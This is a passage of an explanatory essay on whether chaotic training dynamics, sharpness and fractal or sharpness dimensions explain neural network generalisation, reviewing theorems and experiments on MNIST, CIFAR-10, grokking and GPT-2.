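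- **Sharpness-aware minimisation.** This training method is meant to favour flat minima. It lowered the sharpness at both batch sizes, but improved test accuracy only with small batches and could make it slightly worse with large ones.
- **Dropout.** Increasing dropout lowered the sharpness, but too much of it reduced test accuracy.

I think the large-batch result is the best evidence here against the idea that deterministic instability makes large learning rates work. Batches of 5,000 have little sampling noise, and the runs were at the edge of stability, yet higher rates eventually stopped helping. This suggests the benefit with small batches depends on noise. However, Kaur and colleagues did not measure Lyapunov exponents, so the large-batch runs may have had too little chaos for it to help.

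One could still object that sharpness is the wrong measure, since it changes when the weights are merely rescaled. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, used a version that adjusts for this by measuring changes relative to the size of each weight. The results were mostly negative:

- **Image transformers trained on ImageNet.** In 56 models, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, sharpness had almost no correlation with test error, or a negative one.
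- **Fine-tuned CLIP models.** CLIP is a model trained on images and their captions. Among 72 versions, the flatter ones tended to do worse on unusual kinds of image.
- **Fine-tuned BERT models.** In 50 models that differed only in their random seed, the correlation was at most 0.04, even on tests where their accuracy varied widely.
- **Residual networks on CIFAR-10.** Flatter networks did generalise better when they shared the same data augmentation, but not when Andriushchenko and colleagues compared all the networks together.

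Sharpness did correlate with the learning rate. For the residual networks, higher rates came with lower sharpness and better accuracy. For the CLIP models, they came with lower sharpness but worse accuracy on unusual images, probably because large steps erased useful features learned in the original training. Flatness and generalisation can therefore be correlated simply because both depend on the learning rate.

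Extreme sharpness may still be a warning sign. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) derives an upper limit on sharpness and finds that it is associated with test performance. In about 10% of the solutions, the limit was unusually high and the boundaries between classes were badly distorted. But among the other 90%, the flattest network isn't necessarily the best. In one comparison in *The effects of Hessian eigenvalue spectral density type* (2025), the checkpoint with the lowest sharpness had a test accuracy of 55.4%, compared with 56.9% for the one chosen using another Hessian-based measure.

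Tuci and colleagues propose using the dimension of the attractor to explain generalisation, because they argue that no measure taken at a single point can explain it while the weights are still moving.

### Good generalisation without chaos

Some theory predicts good generalisation from stability alone. In *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) study networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained on squared error. They consider every setting of the weights at which the sharpness is at most 2/η, whether or not training has converged.

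In these networks, low sharpness limits a weighted sum of the sizes of the hidden units. If all the training inputs have length at most R and the training loss is L, the sum is at most

1/η − ½ + (R + 1)√(2L)

When the training loss is zero, the limit falls from 24.5 at a learning rate of 0.04 to 2 at 0.4. Larger steps therefore force the network to be simpler in this sense, even if neighbouring runs do not separate.

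How much this helps depends on the data, because a unit gets more weight when more training examples activate it. A unit that responds to only one example gets very little weight, so it can be large and memorise that example's label.

If the inputs lie on a few flat, m-dimensional pieces of a much larger space, most units respond to many examples. Liang and colleagues prove that the generalisation gap then shrinks at least about as fast as n^(−1/(2m + 4)), where n is the number of examples. For straight lines, m is 1 and the exponent is −1/6, whatever the dimension of the surrounding space. This bound shrinks slowly, since halving it takes 64 times as much data.

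If the inputs are instead distinct points on the surface of a sphere, a hidden unit can single out any one of them. Liang and colleagues prove that a network with at most n hidden units can then fit any set of labels, including pure noise, with a sharpness of at most

1 + (D² + 2)/n

where D is the size of the largest label. With 1,000 examples and labels between −1 and 1, this is 1.003, so the solution is linearly stable at learning rates up to about 1.99. Being below the edge of stability does not prevent memorisation.

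They tested this with full-batch gradient descent on 50-dimensional inputs, adding noise of variance 1 to the labels. For inputs on 20 lines, the trained network's mean squared distance from the true values was 0.07, so it had fitted little of the noise. For inputs on a sphere it was 1.02, so the network had fitted the noise almost completely. The same training method can therefore generalise well or badly, depending on the data. But the theory covers only networks with one hidden layer, and it does not show that the runs were free of chaos, because sharpness below 2/η does not guarantee a negative Lyapunov exponent.

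### How could one isolate the effect of chaos?

Raising the learning rate makes steps longer, increases the effect of minibatch noise, lowers the sharpness and may raise the Lyapunov exponent. If test accuracy then peaks near the learning rate where the exponent changes sign, the sweep shows only that the two coincide. Several controls could separate the possible causes:

- **Step size.** Near the onset of sensitivity, some random starts show exponential separation while others at the same learning rate do not. If chaos helps, the networks from the sensitive starts should have higher test accuracy on average. Even then, the starts might differ in some other way that affects both.
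- **Noise.** Repeating the sweep with full-batch gradient descent removes sampling noise. If the peak in test accuracy disappears but the exponents stay positive, noise is the better explanation.
- **Sharpness.** Sharpness-aware minimisation can change the sharpness at a fixed learning rate and batch size. One could then compare runs with similar sharpness but different exponents.
- **The end of training.** Every run should finish at the same low rate and reach the same training loss. Otherwise, a high-rate run may look worse only because its weights are still moving, and a low-rate run because it has not finished learning.

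Herrmann and colleagues deleted the chaotic directions from each update, but this is a poor substitute for these controls because those directions also help lower the loss.

In the closest existing experiment, *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026), a small network was trained to tell cars from trucks by full-batch gradient descent. When it reached the edge of stability, the researchers continued training from that state in two separate runs, one at the same learning rate and one at half the rate. Halving the rate moved the second run away from the edge for a while. They compared the runs after equal amounts of training time, not equal numbers of steps.

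Staying at the edge helped the network learn mislabelled images and images artificially shifted away from the other class, but it slowed learning on typical images and on those near the boundary between the classes. Fitting mislabelled images faster is unlikely to help on unseen data.

Kwag and colleagues also tested how well the two copies resisted small, deliberately misleading changes to images near the class boundary. The copy at the edge did better when boundary images dominated the sharpest direction during training, and worse when the shifted images did. These tests used a single seed, and halving the learning rate changes the step size as well as the stability. Adding slightly perturbed copies to each branch would at least show whether leaving the edge of stability changes the Lyapunov exponent.

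## Can a Lyapunov-type dimension predict the generalisation gap?

In a few experiments, a dimension calculated from the stretching rates of single training steps predicted fairly well which networks had larger generalisation gaps. But the theorem behind this dimension does not imply that chaotic training generalises better than stable training, and several of its assumptions fail for some of the networks tested.

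### From exponents to a dimension

Chaotic attractors are often fractals, and the Lyapunov exponents give an estimate of their dimension. Suppose a system has exponents of 0.3, −0.1 and −0.4 per step. Lengths then grow at a rate of 0.3, areas at 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and volumes at 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.2. Areas grow and volumes shrink, so a set that the motion leaves unchanged should have a dimension between 2 and 3. The Kaplan–Yorke dimension interpolates between the two:

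D = j + (λ₁ + … + λⱼ) / |λⱼ₊₁|

where j is the largest number of exponents, counted from the top, whose sum is not negative. Here j = 2, so D = 2 + 0.2/0.4 = 2.5.

Box counting gives the same answer. After n steps, a small cube has become a box with sides proportional to e^(0.3n), e^(−0.1n) and e^(−0.4n). Covering it with cubes as wide as its shortest side takes about e^(0.7n) × e^(0.3n) = eⁿ cubes. Their width shrinks as e^(−0.4n), so their number grows as the width to the power −2.5, as it would for a set of dimension 2.5.

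Kaplan and Yorke conjectured that D equals the attractor's information dimension, which describes how the attractor fills space at ever finer resolution. Clark notes that mathematicians have proved this only in special cases.

### Why dimension might matter for unseen data

Suppose training had to choose among N networks that were fixed before anyone saw the data, each with a loss between 0 and 1. With n training examples, there is a 95% chance that no network's loss on unseen data exceeds its training loss by more than

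√((ln N + 3) / 2n)

For a million networks and 10,000 examples, this is about 0.03. In real training, there are infinitely many possible weight settings. If they lie on a set of dimension D, about (1/δ)^D balls of radius δ cover the set. Networks in the same small ball have similar losses, so we can count each ball as one network and replace ln N with D ln(1/δ). The bound then depends on D instead of the number of weights.

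In *Hausdorff Dimension, Heavy Tails, and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2020), Şimşekli, Sener and colleagues applied this idea to the path the weights take during training. They modelled SGD as a random process with occasional very large jumps, and assumed that the path was bounded and had a very regular fractal structure.

Birdal and colleagues removed the regularity condition in 2021. They also estimated the dimension more practically, from the shortest tree that joins n recorded points on the path. As n grows, the tree's total length levels off if the points lie along a curve, but grows as √n if they fill a square. The dimension inferred from this growth rate is called the persistent-homology dimension.

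Neither of these bounds requires contraction, where training steps bring neighbouring runs together on average. Camuto, Deligiannidis and colleagues (2021), in *Fractal Structure and Generalization Properties of Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*, bounded the gap using the fractal on which the weights are distributed in the long run. According to Tuci and colleagues, that theory relies on contraction and so does not apply at the edge of stability.

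A fractal can arise without chaos. In the earlier toy problem, SGD fits one weight to the data points 1 and −1, so each step is x → (1 − η)x ± η. At both η = 2/3 and η = 0.5, two copies of the weight trained on the same sequence of data points converge to each other, so the training isn't chaotic. At η = 2/3, each step shrinks the interval from −1 to 1 to a third of its length and moves it to the left or right end. In the long run, the weight's values form a Cantor set, with dimension ln 2/ln 3 ≈ 0.63. At η = 0.5, they fill the whole interval, with dimension 1.

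### The sharpness dimension

Tuci and colleagues use a different set, the random pullback attractor. Its construction uses a fixed sequence of minibatches that extends infinitely far into the past. Runs start at some past time from every point in a large region of weight space and follow the sequence up to the present. As the starting time moves further into the past, the runs' present positions converge to the attractor. The attractor depends on the sequence and moves with every new minibatch.

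In the toy problem, runs with the same draws converge to each other, so the pullback attractor is a single point with dimension 0, even though a single run visits a Cantor set or an interval over time. In chaotic training, runs can stay spread out over a fractal even when they share every minibatch.

The theory measures stretching on this attractor with the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of I − ηH, where H is the minibatch's Hessian. These are the factors |1 − ηh| for all the curvatures h, sorted by size. The kth sharpness index is

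sₖ = E[ max ln σₖ(w) ]

where the maximum is over all points w on the attractor and E averages over the random minibatches. The sharpness dimension is the Kaplan–Yorke formula with sₖ in place of λₖ. It is zero if s₁ is negative, and equals the number of weights if the sum of all the indices is not negative.

### The bound

The main theorem limits G, the largest amount by which the expected loss on unseen data exceeds the training loss anywhere on the attractor:

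G ≤ 2Lδ + 2B√(4D ln(1/δ)/n) + (I + ln(1/ζ))/√n + CB²/√n

Here D is the sharpness dimension and n the number of training examples. The terms have the following roles:

- 2Lδ is the cost of treating all the networks in a ball of radius δ as one. L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the weights.
- The term with D comes from the number of balls. B is the largest possible loss.
- I is the total mutual information between the attractor and the training data, a measure of how strongly the attractor depends on the particular examples drawn.
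- ln(1/ζ) allows for unlucky data. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − ζ − γ, where γ covers cases in which the attractor needs unusually many balls.
- C is a constant that the theorem does not specify.

The bound holds for every sufficiently small δ. A smaller δ reduces the first term but increases the second.

The dimension alone does not determine the gap. A run that contracts in every direction ends at a single point, but that point could be a network that has memorised random labels. The dimension term would then be zero, and the mutual-information term would have to account for most of the gap.

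That term can be very large. In full-batch gradient descent, the training data determine the attractor completely. If the data are continuous and every dataset produces a different attractor, I is infinite and the theorem gives no useful bound. This is a serious limitation because chaos is easiest to identify in deterministic training.

Tuci and colleagues also prove a version that does not use mutual information and instead assumes that replacing a few training examples only slightly changes the losses found on the attractor. This can hold even when training is chaotic, because neighbouring runs can separate while the attractor they move on stays nearly the same. Their experiments measure neither this stability nor the mutual information.

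The bound is also too loose to use as a numerical guarantee. If losses lie between 0 and 1, n is 60,000 and δ is 0.01, the dimension term alone exceeds 1 once D is above about 814. Even the smaller of the two MNIST networks in the experiments, which has 12,960 weights, must have a larger dimension. About 70 of the 784 pixels in MNIST are blank in every training image, so this network, with 16 units in its first layer, has more than 1,000 completely flat directions. Each flat direction has an index of zero, so it never lowers the running sum and counts as a full dimension.

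### Does the bound favour chaos?

If anything, the guarantee is stronger for stable training, because more stretching raises the sharpness dimension and, with the other terms fixed, loosens the bound. The dimension is below the number of weights whenever training steps shrink volumes overall. Stable training can do that too, so a lower dimension is not unique to the edge of stability, which Tuci and colleagues present as the regime in which a lower-dimensional attractor controls generalisation. Generalisation bounds do not require chaos either, since Liang and colleagues proved theirs for networks below the edge of stability.

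A positive leading index does not establish chaos either, because it measures the largest one-step stretching anywhere on the attractor. In the double well at a learning rate of 0.4, ignoring distant starts, which diverge, almost every run converges to a minimum, where the Lyapunov exponent is ln 0.2, about −1.61. But runs that start very close to the hump at w = 0 take a very long time to leave it. However long ago training began, some of them have not yet reached a minimum, so the pullback attractor is the whole interval from −1 to 1. Stretching is greatest at the hump, where each step multiplies differences by 1.4. The leading index is therefore ln 1.4, about +0.34, although almost no run behaves chaotically.

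The proof first bounds the attractor's dimension with long-run growth rates, which are closer to true Lyapunov exponents. It then replaces them with the one-step indices, whose sums are at least as large. The replacement keeps the bound valid but loosens it and weakens the link between the dimension and chaos.

### Do real networks meet the assumptions?

The theorem requires a bounded loss, but cross-entropy has no upper limit. It also requires the training map to be twice continuously differentiable, but in a ReLU network the map is not even continuous, because the gradient jumps when a unit switches on or off. Smooth activation functions avoid this second problem.

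All runs must also end up in a bounded region. This condition fails on MNIST without weight decay, because the blank pixels mean that some combinations of first-layer weights never change from their starting values. Runs that start far apart in those directions stay far apart, so they cannot all converge to one bounded attractor.

Two further conditions are hard to reconcile with simple examples of chaos:

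- No training step may flatten a direction completely, so no curvature on the attractor can equal 1/η. In the double well, chaos depends on the map folding back on itself, and the folds are exactly where the curvature is 1/η.
- Volumes must grow at the same long-run rate along every path on the attractor. In the double well at η = 2, typical runs separate at a rate of ln 3 per step, but a run that bounces between √2 and −√2 has an exponent of ln 9.

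Weaker assumptions might be enough, and Tuci and colleagues list this as future work. For now, the experiments are better evidence than the theorem about whether the dimension is useful, because a quantity can appear in a valid bound and still predict badly. Andriushchenko and colleagues give the example of the VC dimension, a classical measure of how many different labellings a model can fit, which typically correlates with generalisation in the opposite direction from what its bound suggests.

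### Measuring it at one checkpoint

Tuci and colleagues take the weights from near the end of training, calculate ln|1 − ηh| for each eigenvalue h of the Hessian on random minibatches, and average the results, because nobody can search a real network's whole attractor for the strongest stretching. Their estimate therefore describes typical one-step stretching at a single point.

This estimate can still indicate a fractal where there is none. At η = 1.1, the two independent double-well weights from earlier swap values at every step. At any checkpoint, the step stretches one direction by a factor of 2.01 and shrinks the other to 0.09 of its length. The logarithms are 0.70 and −2.41, so the estimated dimension is 1 + 0.70/2.41 ≈ 1.29. But the directions swap roles at every step, so both shrink over two steps, and the run has settled on a cycle of two points, which has dimension 0.

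The calculation needs the entire Hessian spectrum, which takes a lot of computation to obtain. An exact calculation is feasible for a network with 12,960 weights, whose Hessian has about 168 million entries. For larger networks, Tuci and colleagues use stochastic Lanczos quadrature, which estimates the distribution of eigenvalues from products of the Hessian with random vectors.

Most eigenvalues are close to zero, so small errors can add up. In a model with 124 million weights, an error of 0.000001 in each logarithm can change their sum by 124. The estimates may therefore depend on how the method smooths the spectrum near zero.

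### The experiments

Tuci and colleagues ranked the networks by each measure and by generalisation gap, then compared the rankings using Kendall's coefficient. This is the share of pairs of networks that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They also used a granulated version, which compares only networks that differ in a single setting, such as the learning rate, and then averages the results.

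The first network, which had three layers and 12,960 weights, was trained on MNIST by SGD for 250 epochs at each combination of five learning rates and five batch sizes. The exact sharpness dimension had the strongest correlation with the gap, and the Lanczos estimate also correlated well with it. The leading index alone had a weak negative correlation, so networks with more stretching in their most stretched direction tended, if anything, to have smaller gaps. The persistent-homology dimensions did not track the gap. With only 25 networks, the correlation between an unrelated measure and the gap would have a standard deviation of about 0.14, so weak correlations are little evidence of a relationship.

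They repeated this with a five-layer network of 278,800 weights. The estimated sharpness dimension gave the best ranking across the whole grid. A persistent-homology dimension did slightly better by the averaged granulated coefficient, though several measures were close together. Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues (2024) had used one of these, a sum of powers of the edge lengths in the shortest tree, in *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*.

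Another experiment was about grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts getting unseen examples right only much later, often suddenly. Small networks learned to add two numbers modulo 97 from 40% of the 9,409 possible pairs. Across 100 checkpoints from each run, the sharpness dimension correlated with the gap about as well as the tree measure or better. The sharpness and the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues were less reliable.

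In one run of a three-layer network, the dimension rose while test accuracy improved slowly, fell sharply when accuracy jumped, and rose again after accuracy reached 100%. Tuci and colleagues take the sharp fall as a sign that the dimension captures the jump. But the later rise came after the generalisation gap had closed, so the dimension can change a lot without any change in generalisation. Checkpoints from one run are not independent, so a high correlation across them is weak evidence that the dimension predicts the gap.

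The largest model was the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Tuci and colleagues trained it from scratch on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles with only about two million words, so it could easily overfit. They used 25 combinations of settings for SGD, 25 for SGD with momentum and 36 for AdamW. The smoothed estimates of the sharpness dimension had the most consistent positive correlations with the gap. Ordinary sharpness was unreliable, and under AdamW it had a strong negative correlation.

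The AdamW result looks like the best evidence that the measure is useful in practice, but it is the furthest from the theory. The matrix I − ηH describes a step of plain gradient descent. AdamW uses rescaling and momentum, so its training map stretches differences by other amounts. The dimension measured for AdamW therefore summarises the Hessian and the learning rate but does not estimate the attractor's dimension.

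Such a summary could be informative even if it had no connection to chaos. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Rényi Sharpness*, also argue that generalisation depends on the whole Hessian spectrum, particularly on how unevenly its eigenvalues are spread.

### Is the learning rate doing the predicting?

The settings of a training run can predict its generalisation gap better than a fractal dimension does. *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions of the persistent-homology dimension, one based on distances between weights and the other on differences in loss on the training examples. The tests covered a grid of six learning rates and six batch sizes. The table gives Kendall's coefficient with the gap.

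| Network and data | Dimension from weights | Dimension from losses | Learning rate ÷ batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, MNIST | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.84 |
| 7 layers, MNIST | 0.61 | 0.71 | −0.90 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.69 | −0.14 | −0.91 |
| 5 layers, house prices | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 7 layers, house prices | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.10 |

On the image tasks, the ratio of learning rate to batch size ranked the networks better than either dimension did, and higher ratios went with smaller gaps. When Tan and colleagues held the batch size fixed and adjusted for the learning rate, much of the correlation between the weight-based dimension and the gap disappeared, especially at large batch sizes. The correlation for the loss-based dimension weakened less. The ratio predicted the gap poorly on house prices, so it does not explain every correlation between dimension and gap.

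The same problem could be worse for the sharpness dimension because its formula includes the learning rate, so two networks with identical Hessians have different dimensions if their learning rates differ. Granulated coefficients remove the learning rate's effect only when the batch size alone varies, and Tuci and colleagues did not include the ratio of learning rate to batch size among the measures they compared.

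Tan and colleagues also changed the generalisation gap by means other than the learning rate. They first trained networks to reach deliberately bad starting weights, then trained them normally. These networks generalised worse than those started from random weights, but for a five-layer network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, neither dimension was correspondingly higher. Neither dimension tracked the gap when they varied the width of a convolutional network. Applying these two tests to the sharpness dimension would show whether it predicts differences in generalisation that the learning rate does not cause.
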